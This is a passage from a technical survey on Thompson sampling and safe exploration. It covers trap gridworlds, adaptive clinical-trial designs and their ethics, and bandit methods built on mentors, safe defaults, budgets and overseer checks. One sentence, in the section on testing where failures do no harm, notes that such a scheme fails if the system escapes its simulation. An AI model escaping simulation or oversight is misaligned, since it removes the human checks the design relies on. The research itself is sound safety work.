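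Opus and Thompson sampling won almost the same share of sales, 67.8% and 66.4%, but Opus made $2.39 per sale and Thompson sampling $1.17, so they differed mostly in pricing. Ahmed and colleagues told the Thompson sampling seller only whether it won each sale, while the language models also saw the winning product and its price. The result shows that a simple sampling rule is a respectable competitor, but not which seller explores better.

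### A grid with traps

None of the learners described so far could suffer lasting harm. A bad choice led to an ignored advertisement, an unopened email or a lost sale, and the next round began as usual. Companies can let a rule experiment on thumbnails because failures there do little damage. Good results in these settings support the theorems about ordinary bandits but are not evidence that the rule is safe when an action can be fatal.

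Cohen and colleagues tested that danger. Their agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and hidden traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and every dispenser was at least five moves from the start. Each square was a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on, and each of those steps cancelled out the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser.

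In simulations averaged over 20 runs, the three exploring agents from the previous section, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all kept exploring until they fell into traps. The agents started with a prior under which any unknown square was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Thompson sampling samples a complete map from its beliefs and plans a route that avoids the traps on that map. For squares it has no information about, the map is a random guess, so the plan gives no protection from real traps there. Even the shortest route to a dispenser crosses four other squares. If each is a trap with probability 0.2, all four are safe only 41% of the time.

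A learner that maximised its expected reward under the same beliefs would instead explore too little. Entering an unknown square has a one in four chance of bringing −30 per step forever and the same chance of finding a dispenser that gives an average reward of 0.75 per step, so the learner would stay where it was and receive nothing. Cohen and colleagues did not include such an agent, but by this calculation, exploring less would not alone have solved the task.

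Their own agent, Mentee, left its exploration to a mentor, handing over control when it expected to learn enough from doing so. This happened on about 7% of steps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the three exploring agents and also better than the mentor, because it could return to dispensers that the mentor had found by chance. The mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser, and Mentee was slow to go back.

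The researchers repeated the test with several other random seeds and found similar results. The experiment was small, though, and Mentee had an advantage over the other agents because its mentor already knew where every trap was. The comparison shows how valuable that knowledge is, but not how to acquire it safely.

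## Clinical trials, where a failure can be a death

A death in a clinical trial is final for the patient, but Thompson sampling continues and chooses the next patient's treatment with slightly better information. The trial is therefore an ordinary bandit problem for the algorithm. It counts a death as one failure and adds one to the treatment's β, exactly as it does when a tumour fails to shrink.

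### From a probability to an allocation

Response-adaptive randomization changes each patient's chance of receiving a treatment as results come in. Under Thompson's original rule, that chance equals the posterior probability p that the treatment is the better one. Designers usually weaken the rule so that a few early results cannot move the odds too far. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, write the weakened version for two treatments as

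chance of receiving A = p^c / (p^c + (1−p)^c).

With c = 1, this is Thompson's rule. With c = 0, it is a coin toss.

Suppose treatment A is better with probability 0.9. Thompson's rule gives A to the next patient with probability 0.9, and setting c = 1/2 reduces that to 0.75. A third version sets c to n/(2N), where n is the number of patients so far and N is the planned maximum. In a trial of up to 200 patients, if the probability that A is better stays at 0.9, this version gives A to the next patient with probability 0.53 after 20 patients, 0.63 after 100 and 0.75 at the end.

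Another way to restrain the rule is to cap the probability of assigning each treatment. With limits of 10% and 90%, a treatment that is almost certainly worse still goes to one patient in ten. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* instead gives some prior probability to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good, which moves the assignment probabilities towards an even split. In its simulations, a prior probability of 0.75 for that hypothesis performed much like a design with both the cap and c = n/2N.

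### How many patients get the worse treatment

Thall and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of up to 200 patients for each design. Treatment A succeeded 25% of the time and treatment B 35%. The adaptive designs stopped as soon as either treatment was better with probability above 0.99. One equal-randomization design used the same rule, and another checked the results only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 patients.

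| Design | Average patients on A (worse) and B | Chance that A gets over 20 more patients than B | Chance of declaring B better | Chance of declaring a winner if both succeed 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, c = 1 | 48 and 114 | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| Thompson, c = 1/2 | 52 and 89 | 7% | 41% | 24% |
| Thompson, c = n/2N | 57 and 78 | 3% | 44% | 25% |
| Equal, constant checks | 67 and 67 | 0% | 46% | 24% |
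| Equal, four checks | 90 and 90 | 0% | 34% | 5% |

On average, Thompson's rule gives more patients the better treatment. But in one trial in seven, it gives many more patients the worse treatment, and in the worst 2.5% of trials the difference is at least 164 patients. This happens when the better treatment does badly in its first few patients, which is also how the rare runs with very large regret arise. Thall and colleagues conclude that average patient numbers are a poor guide to such designs, and that adaptive randomization is not, in general, more ethical.

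Simple precautions reduce the danger. Splitting the first 20 patients equally between the treatments lowers the 14% to about 8%, with almost no effect on the trial's ability to find the better treatment. Damping lowers it further but gives up most of the benefit. With c = n/2N, only about 10 fewer patients receive A than under an equal split with the same stopping rule.

### Statistical power

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Adaptive allocation can reduce it by leaving too few patients on one treatment for a reliable comparison. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, measured this loss for several bandit rules, including Thompson sampling with c = n/2N. Their first trial had 148 patients, a control treatment that succeeded 30% of the time and a new one that succeeded 50%. Their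 second had 423 patients and added two treatments no better than the control.

| Rule | Power, two treatments | Average successes (best possible 74) | Power, four treatments | Average successes (best possible 211.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 81% | 59.2 | 81% | 148.0 |
| Damped Thompson | 80% | 64.9 | 88% | 172.2 |
| Greedy | 23% | 67.8 | 21% | 184.9 |
| Gittins index | 36% | 70.2 | 43% | 198.3 |

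The greedy rule produced more successes than Thompson sampling on average, but in 17% of the two-treatment trials it stopped giving patients the better treatment. The Gittins index did this in only 0.35% of trials, but its statistical power was low because it left an average of only 19 patients on the control.

Damped Thompson sampling did well on both measures, especially with four treatments, where it gave the best one to 53% of patients instead of the 25% under an equal split. By symmetry, the other three treatments received about 66 patients each instead of 106. The larger group on the best treatment roughly compensates for the smaller control group, so the comparison between them is about as precise as under an equal split. The false positive rate also rose, from 4.7% to 5.6%, so some of the apparent gain in power may come from a looser test.

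Villar and colleagues also found that reserving one patient in four for the control raised the Gittins index's power in the four-treatment trial from 43% to 93%, while the trial still averaged 182 successes. Their simulations assume that each patient's result arrives before the next patient enrols, which is realistic only for quick outcomes or slow recruitment.

### Bias and changing patients

An adaptive trial can also give a biased estimate of how much better one treatment is than another. If a treatment's early patients do badly by chance, few later patients receive it, so its estimated benefit tends to stay too low. A treatment whose early patients do well by chance is given to many more, and their results correct the estimate.

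In the simulations with success rates of 25% and 35%, undamped Thompson sampling overstated the true difference of 10 percentage points by 5.2 points on average, while the equal design with constant checks overstated it by 6.4. With four checks, the error was 1.7 points. Most of this bias therefore comes from stopping at the first impressive result rather than from adaptive allocation.

Thompson sampling is more clearly the cause of a misleading result when the patients change during the trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but the first 100 patients each have a 25% chance of recovery and the next 100, who are less ill, have a 45% chance. The first 100 are split evenly between the treatments, but A does better early on by chance, so 80 of the next 100 get A. A then has an expected success rate of 37% and B one of 31%, only because more of the healthier patients got A. With an equal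 split, both would have an expected rate of 35%.

When Thall and colleagues let success rates rise by 20 points over the trial, the chance of declaring a winner between equal treatments rose from 18% to 36% under Thompson's rule. With equal allocation and four checks, the chance rose from 5% to 8%. Analysts can correct for such changes by comparing only patients who enrolled at about the same time, but this helps little if hardly any of those patients received one of the treatments.

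### Korn and Freidlin's challenge

In 2011 Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin published an influential simulation study, *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization: Is It Useful?* They compared Thompson's rule, using c = n/2N and a cap of 80%, with fixed ratios of 1:1 and 2:1 in trials without early stopping. They found "modest to no benefit" for the patients in the trial. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, considered the finding important because fixed ratios are much simpler to run.

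Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, publish a reply that missed the journal's deadline in 2011. It argues that a fair comparison must give every design the same power, 80%, and then count treatment failures. With success rates of 20% for the control and 35% for the new treatment, it reports these results:

| Design | Patients needed | Expected failures in the trial |
|---|---|---|
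| Equal | 219 | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 for the new treatment | 240 | 168 |
| Damped Thompson | 218 | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang's rule | 210 | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's rule aims for a moderate imbalance based on the square roots of the estimated success rates. The reply reports nine fewer failures under this rule than under an equal split, but the rule also enrols nine fewer patients, who still need treatment. If we follow 240 patients under every design, and those outside the trial receive the better treatment, the totals are about 173 failures for the equal split, 168 for the 2:1 ratio, 166 for damped Thompson sampling and 170 for Hu and Zhang's rule. Damped Thompson sampling has the fewest failures, but only about six or seven fewer than the equal split and two fewer than the 2:1 ratio.

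However, a 2:1 ratio helps only if the designer guesses correctly which treatment is better. In a comment published with the reply, Sofía Villar points out that Korn and Freidlin never consider a case where the control is better, although this does sometimes happen, even in late-stage trials. Villar also argues that an equal split does not always give the most information, contrary to common belief. The most informative split assigns patients to each treatment in proportion to √(q(1−q)), where q is the treatment's success rate. With rates of 70% and 95%, only 32% of patients get the better treatment, so maximizing power conflicts directly with doing what is best for patients in the trial.

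### Two real trials

A trial in patients with advanced soft tissue sarcoma compared the drug gemcitabine alone with gemcitabine plus docetaxel. It split the first 30 patients equally between the two treatments. After that, the odds of receiving each treatment depended on its estimated chances of success and failure, weighted by physicians' judgements of how much each outcome mattered. Failure meant that the cancer progressed or the patient died. The odds also depended on the type of sarcoma and whether the patient had received pelvic radiation.

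73 patients received the combination and 49 received gemcitabine alone. Treatment failed in 39 patients in each group, which was 53% of those on the combination and 80% of those on gemcitabine alone. At those rates, an even split of the 122 patients would have led to about 81 failures instead of 78, so the reduction was about as small as the simulations suggest.

Clinic staff often entered patients' details wrongly on the trial's website. For one group of patients, these errors raised the computed chance of receiving the combination to 96% by the end of the trial, when it should have been 52%. Thall and colleagues, two of whom had designed the trial, attribute the lack of harm to "sheer luck", because the combination turned out to be better in every group.

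An earlier trial in Michigan shows how little evidence an adaptive design can produce. In 1985 doctors reported a test of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, on newborns with failing lungs. The design raised the odds of assigning whichever treatment was succeeding, using a simpler rule than Thompson's. Only one of the 12 babies received conventional treatment, and that baby died. The 11 who received ECMO survived. Critics objected that one baby could not show how well conventional treatment worked, and *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that opponents of adaptive randomization still often cite the trial. James Ware, the statistician for a later ECMO trial, accepted that simultaneous control groups would give stronger evidence. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, he still chose an adaptive design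 because he did not want to keep randomizing infants once the results strongly favoured one treatment.

### Protection from outside the rule

Thompson sampling only compares treatments with each other. If two treatments each kill 30% of patients, the rule keeps dividing patients between them, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and giving neither treatment is not one of the arms. Someone has to add a limit on acceptable harm.

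One such limit might stop a treatment when the probability that its death rate exceeds 20% is above 0.95. Starting from a flat prior, two deaths among the first five patients give a probability of 0.90, so the treatment continues. Three deaths give 0.98, so it stops, even if the other treatment has done worse. But this limit cannot protect the patients whose deaths trigger it. They rely for protection on earlier tests and on consent, which lets them refuse the risk.

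Those earlier tests include dose-finding trials, where assigning patients equally among all doses would be unethical because little is known about any of the doses and the highest could be lethal. Doctors treat a few patients at a time and choose each new dose from the results so far, within safety limits. Many such designs are greedy and can settle on a poor dose. Thall and colleagues, who oppose adaptive randomization in most comparative trials, recommend some of it in dose-finding once the first results are in. They accept that it does slightly worse in some cases because it does much better in those where the greedy method fails badly. The randomization is still restricted to doses within the safety limits.

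Stopping rules also drop treatments that are merely unpromising. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes a leukaemia trial that compared a standard drug combination with two new ones. While all three remained in the trial, each patient had a fixed one-third chance of being assigned the standard combination. After 24 patients, the chance of being assigned one of the new combinations had fallen to just over 7%, so the researchers dropped it. The trial stopped after 34 patients.

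An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping a trial. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* that stopping rules written in advance are better than leaving the committee to improvise, because they define how much evidence makes further harm avoidable. The committee also needs some freedom, since a written rule may not cover an unusual pattern of deaths. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance lets a committee's recommendations depart from the planned algorithm.

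### The ethical dispute

Supporters of adaptive randomization argue from the interests of the patients in the trial. Villar and colleagues quote Don Berry, who said that bandit problems explicitly assume a goal of treating patients effectively "in the trial as well as out", and called that goal controversial. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues that if companies use Thompson sampling when only advertising revenue is at stake, the case for it should be at least as strong when patients' lives are at stake. This argument is not convincing on its own, because higher stakes increase the harm from a wrong conclusion as well as the harm from giving a patient the worse treatment. A website can also repeat its test far more easily than a clinical trial can.

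Opponents give more weight to future patients. Thall advises anyone offered adaptive randomization for a comparative trial to "Just Say No". Robertson, Lee and colleagues quote this advice in a 2023 review of the dispute. Thall, Fox and Wathen also argued against the method to cancer specialists in *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2015).

In their simulations with success rates of 25% and 45%, undamped Thompson sampling and the equal design with four checks use almost the same number of patients, 128 and 130. Thompson sampling gives the worse treatment to 24 patients, compared with 65 under the equal design, which produces about 8 more successes. But it identifies the better treatment in only 59% of trials, compared with 86%. If doctors keep using the worse treatment unless the trial declares the other better, Thompson sampling loses 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 expected successes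 per later patient relative to the equal design. After about 150 later patients, those losses cancel the gain.

In Villar and colleagues' two-treatment trial, damped Thompson sampling gained 5.7 successes and lost only 1.4 percentage points of power. By the same reasoning, the break-even point is about 2,000 later patients, though this figure is rough because the difference in power is so small.

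The best design therefore depends on how many people have the disease. Villar and colleagues simulated a rare disease with 80 patients and four treatments with success rates between 30% and 60%. An equal split averaged 36 successes and had a power of only 30%. The Whittle index, a version of the Gittins index for trials of fixed length, averaged 42.7 successes but had a power of 10%. When most people with a disease are in the trial, few others remain to benefit from a firmer conclusion, so the case for favouring the participants is much stronger.

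There is also disagreement about what doctors owe each patient. Many ethicists justify randomization by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, observes that if equipoise requires complete indifference, the first results end it, and that adaptive randomization is only a partial remedy because some patients still get the treatment that looks worse. A patient who wants the best available odds should prefer the greedy choice to a 75% chance of it. Adaptive randomization is easier to defend as a compromise between groups of patients than as the best option for each one.

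Regulators have not settled the dispute, but in recent drafts they ask for evidence that would inform it. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed a draft on adaptive trials in June 2025, and the FDA issued it for comment that September. In January 2026 the FDA published a separate draft on Bayesian methods. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that in this second draft the FDA expects sponsors to define success in advance, justify their priors and show how the design would perform, often by simulation. Simulations of an adaptive trial can reveal the one-in-seven chance that many more patients will get the worse treatment, if sponsors report more than averages.

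Baas and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2025 workshop with 113 participants, want researchers to justify their choice whether they adapt the odds of assigning each treatment or keep them fixed. They accept that some trials should keep fixed odds, for instance when patients' prospects may change substantially over time and the planned analysis could not easily correct for the change.

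## Changed rules meant to prevent catastrophe

In a clinical trial, people outside the algorithm limit the harm it can do. Researchers have also tried to build such limits into the learning rule. A useful test is the earlier fatal example, in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per round and an untried action either gives 1 per round (probability 0.1) or kills the learner. Ordinary Thompson sampling soon tries the untried action.

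### Scoring arms by their bad outcomes

The smallest change is a risk-averse version of Thompson sampling, which still draws a hypothesis but ranks the arms by a score that accounts for risk instead of by average reward. One such score, mean-variance, is the average reward minus a constant ρ times the variance. Another, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

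Suppose a risky arm has a 99% chance of paying 1 and a 1% chance of losing 20, while a safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm averages 0.79, so the ordinary rule favors it. Its variance is 4.37, so with ρ = 0.1 its mean-variance score is 0.35, below the safe arm's 0.5. Its worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that lose 20 and another 4% that pay 1, so its CVaR at that level is −3.2, also below the safe arm's 0.5.

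In the fatal case, neither score changes what the learner does. Under the favourable hypothesis, the untried action always gives a reward of 1, so its variance is zero and its worst outcomes are as good as its best. The learner still draws that hypothesis with probability 0.1, and when it does, it takes the action. The danger comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, but both scores measure only the spread of outcomes under the hypothesis drawn.

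A designer could instead apply the score to the learner's predictions averaged over the hypotheses. The worst 5% of outcomes are then all deaths, so the learner refuses, and it would do so even if the favourable hypothesis had a probability of 0.9. But this is no longer Thompson sampling, and it has the greedy rule's weakness. When the bad outcome is an ordinary failure with a one-time loss of 0.5, the one-round score is the same as it is for death, so the learner still refuses and gives up an expected gain of about 50 over 1,000 rounds.

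Either way, the bad outcome must be in the prior or in the data. If the risky arm above has a 1% chance of losing 20 on each play, 61% of learners will not have seen a loss after 50 plays. Any of them that estimates the variance from those plays alone will put it at zero. The problem is worse with death, because no living learner's record contains one. Cohen and colleagues list stricter criteria, such as maximising the lowest expected reward among all plausible models. That would keep the learner away from the untried action as long as the fatal model remained plausible, but someone would still have to include that model among those the learner considers.

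### Starting from an action known to be safe

Conservative bandit algorithms begin with a default action whose average reward the learner knows. They allow exploration only while the learner's total reward is sure to stay above some share of what the default would have earned. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the share is 90%. After n plays of the default and one experiment that earns nothing, the total of 0.5n must be at least 0.45 × (n+1). The learner can therefore run its first experiment after nine plays of the default, and one more after every further nine.

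Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that methods with a safe fallback generally assume that the harm in any one round has a limit and that the default satisfies the constraint by a known margin. The guarantees usually weaken as that margin shrinks. If the share in the example were 99%, each experiment would need 99 safe rounds.

A fatal action violates the assumption about harm. If the algorithm counts a death as one round with no reward, it permits the untried action in round 10. If it correctly counts the loss of all later rounds, then in a run of 1,000 rounds it must first collect a reward of 450, which takes 900 safe rounds. The constraint then permits the fatal action, because a death in the last tenth of the run loses at most 10% of the total reward. Only a separate and very large penalty for death would rule it out.

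Safe linear Thompson sampling limits the harm of each choice instead of the running total. It assumes that an action's reward and its harm are both weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights. Suppose a drug's harm is b times the dose, doctors accept a harm of up to 1, and they know that a dose of 1 is safe. After some patients have received that dose, measurements of mild side effects show that b is between 0.3 and 0.5. A dose of 2 then causes a harm of at most 1 for every plausible value of b. The learner still draws a hypothesis about the benefits, but it picks the best dose under that hypothesis from those up to 2. If more data lower the upper limit on b to 0.4, the learner can consider doses up to 2.5.

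This would save the agent in the fatal case. Playing the safe action gives no information about the untried one, so the algorithm never certifies the untried one as safe. In the dosing example, the protection depends on assuming that harm rises in proportion to dose. If the drug were harmless up to a dose of 1.8 and lethal above it, the side effects at a dose of 1 could lead the algorithm to certify a lethal dose of 2.

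### A budget that can run out

In another group of models, the learner has a budget that can run out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds each reward, which may be negative, to a starting budget, and play stops if the budget reaches zero. In a drug trial, an ethics committee might set the budget to the total harm it will accept before stopping the trial.

They prove that no policy can keep its regret sublinear in this problem. For example, say one arm wins a coin 60% of the time and the other 40%, and each loses a coin otherwise. The learner starts with one coin and doesn't know which arm is better. Someone who knew would have a probability of 1 − 0.4/0.6, or 0.333, of never going broke, by the gambler's formula used earlier. The learner has to guess, so it wins its first play with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. Even if it then discovered the better arm at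 once, its chance of never going broke from two coins would be 5/9, so its overall chance of survival is at most 0.278. Survivors win 0.2 coins per round on average, so the 0.056 difference in survival lowers the learner's average winnings by at least 0.011 coins per round for the rest of the run, whatever it learns later.

Riou and colleagues therefore settle for a policy whose reward cannot be raised in one problem without being lowered in another. They derive the lowest achievable probability of ruin and policies that reach it. Early rounds matter most, so from the start a learner has to favour arms that seem good, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm uses those rounds to experiment. They add that risk-averse scores like those above may suggest useful strategies but were designed for a game that does not end early.

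Veroutis and Godin (2024) tested a practical rule in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*. For each arm, the rule simulates 100 possible futures by drawing repeatedly from the rewards that arm has already produced. The arm's score is the final gain estimated from these simulations, minus λ times the estimated chance of ruin, plus the usual upper-confidence bonus. The test used eight arms with average rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, a starting budget of 0.5, and 1,000 runs of up to 500 rounds each.

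| Rule | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Ruin-averse, λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Ruin-averse, λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Ruin-averse, λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Ruin-averse, λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Up to λ = 100, more caution raised both survival and earnings, because a learner that goes broke stops earning. Beyond that, more caution raised survival slightly but lowered earnings somewhat. Even the most cautious version went broke in a quarter of the runs.

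This rule would not help in the fatal case. It can score an arm only after playing it, so like other upper-confidence rules it would try the fatal action within the first two rounds, whatever the value of λ. A budget usually runs down over many plays, which gives the learner time to become careful, but a fatal action uses up the whole budget at once.

### Testing where failures do no harm

The forum post *Online Learning 2* describes researcher Jessica Taylor's idea for a model in which the learner meets catastrophes before they can hurt anyone. During an exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms because the choices are only simulated or because human overseers evaluate them without carrying them out. It then picks one arm to use in the real world. An arm's payoff is its reward minus a penalty, which is its risk of catastrophe divided by a very small tolerance. With a tolerance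 of one in a million, a certain catastrophe would cancel the rewards of a million perfect rounds.

A standard bandit algorithm performs poorly on such payoffs. If an arm causes a catastrophe in only one situation in a million, a learner that tests situations at random needs about a million tests to find that situation. The proposed learner has a guess about which situations are dangerous and tests those more often. If the guess gives the dangerous situation a probability of 1%, the learner finds it after about 100 tests. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it never understates the relative danger of a situation by more than a known factor, but it can otherwise be inaccurate. The number of tests then depends on that factor and not on the tolerance.

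The model also works without a separate exploration phase. At each step, the learner picks an arm and decides at random whether to submit its choice for checking. A checked step earns no reward but does no harm. The chance of a check rises with the estimated risk and reaches 1 when the risk is high enough. The risk estimates must never be too low, and on the whole they can be too high by at most a constant factor. Regret and the number of checks can then both grow as slowly as T^(5/6), however small the tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 checks in a million steps.

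Either version would save the agent in the fatal case, provided that the simulator or the overseer could correctly predict what the untried action does. A wrong guess would then do almost no harm, as in the earlier version where failures were minor. Both versions also assume that some arm carries no risk. A warehouse robot can stand still, but a car at speed on a motorway may have no safe action. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm in every situation may be very hard to find, and that the method fails if the system can escape from its simulation.

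### Letting a mentor explore

Mentee, the agent that did best in Cohen and colleagues' grid of traps, leaves exploration to a mentor, which can be any trusted person or policy. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. It has one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about the mentor's policy, and it updates those about the mentor's policy only when the mentor acts.

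The rule for handing over works as follows. Let V(m, k) be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. Information here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before. The probability of handing over is

Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, η × V(m, k)/m),

where the sum runs over every m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m−1, as far back as the record goes. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks. The weights 1/(m²(m+1)) add up to 1, so the result is never more than 1. Mentee counts recent values of V as well as the current one so that the mentor has a good chance of finishing a manoeuvre that takes several steps.

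Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor tends to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee looks only a limited distance ahead. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. If it kept handing over control with some fixed probability, it would repeatedly gain at least a fixed amount of information, and the total would eventually exceed what there was to learn. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it switches to that policy if its own is worse.

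These results do not guarantee that Mentee survives. Like asymptotic optimality, they measure Mentee's performance only from its present situation, which may be a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely but acknowledge that it might still destroy itself when acting on its own judgement.

The fatal case shows how this could happen. Suppose Mentee assigns probability 0.6 to the untried action being good, and equal probability to the mentor always playing safe and always taking the untried action. One step by the mentor would reveal which policy it follows, for an expected information gain of 0.69. Half the time it would also reveal what the action does, which adds 0.34 to the expected gain. With η = 1, Mentee hands control to the mentor in the first round with probability 0.56. The mentor in fact always plays safe. Mentee learns this, but it doesn't infer that the mentor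 may have a good reason, because it treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. When it next acts for itself, it takes the untried action because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and by its own estimate it dies with probability 0.4.

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, closes this gap with a stricter rule. By Cohen and colleagues' account, her agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. In the fatal case, the agent would never try the untried action unless the mentor had done so. The drawback is that the agent may wait a long time to see the best action. If the mentor chooses it only once in a thousand visits to a state, the agent needs about a thousand visits under the mentor's control to see it once.

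### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's rule works when the same states keep coming back. A doctor or driver never meets exactly the same situation twice, so an agent doing such work has to judge which past advice applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem with a different measure of success. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

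The product is a much stricter measure than a sum. If the payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the sum is 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the product is only 0.37. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as runs get longer, so that the agent's *total* chance of catastrophe comes close to the mentor's. They also want the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

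An assumption called local generalization makes the mentor's answers useful in other situations. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from its chance under the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The constant L limits how quickly the advice can become less reliable as that distance grows.

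Even with this assumption, asking the mentor only rarely fails in general. If the share of rounds an agent spends asking tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a case where the mentor is certain to be safe.

The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, which the agent cannot infer from other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk of catastrophe is L/2 divided by the number of sections. If L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 20,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent can ask about at most 5% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and is wrong about 475,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, but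 together they leave a 0.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

That construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complex. Occasional requests for help are enough if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. Either the class must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of choices it can produce, and the situations must not be too concentrated in one place, or the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows situations to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. For example, the class of rules of the form "operate if the tumour is wider than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1.

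Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered wrongly. In other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights, much as Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis. It takes the action that policy recommends only if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation before, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and checking for similarity keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

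The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T rounds, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds and one feature, these formulas give a regret of about 0.01 and about 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a regret of about 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask in most rounds and still have no useful guarantee.

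In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), adds ordinary rewards and actions with permanent effects. It begins with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the first choice fixes all later rewards, as in the earlier example from Leike's thesis. The agent can only guess which choice is better, so any guarantee has to rely on outside help.

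They prove that, under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions can both be sublinear even when some mistakes are permanent, the number of states is infinite, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent's regret is nearly 1 per round, even though it would still count as asymptotically optimal.

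The central step shows that an agent good at avoiding catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Catastrophe here can mean any mistake that takes the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If the total chance of such a mistake is 0.01, even losing every later reward reduces total reward by at most about 0.01 × T on average. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's, covered only a finite number of states, and hers also assumed a finite number of hypotheses. The new rates are still slow, since regret and the number of questions both grow on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or about 32,000 in a million rounds with one feature and 530,000 with ten.

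This algorithm would protect the agent in the fatal case. In the first round the agent has no past advice, so it asks the mentor. If the mentor takes the safe action, the agent can repeat it without asking, because every later round looks the same. Whenever the policy it draws recommends the untried action, the agent asks again, because it has never seen the mentor take that action.

### Caution without a mentor

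A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every machine. Liaw and Plaut, in work presented at AISTATS 2026, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it has already learned. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

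They show that caution is necessary when very unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite. For some reward functions, any algorithm that commits in the first round regardless of what it sees, or does so with some fixed probability, then has infinite expected regret. This would include a Thompson sampling learner that ignored how unfamiliar the situation was.

They also show that in some problems no algorithm can have sublinear regret, however cautious it is. For example, suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units away, and L = 1. Committing may earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time, and the agent cannot tell which without trying. It may miss a total of 1,000 if it never commits, or lose 999 if it commits once.

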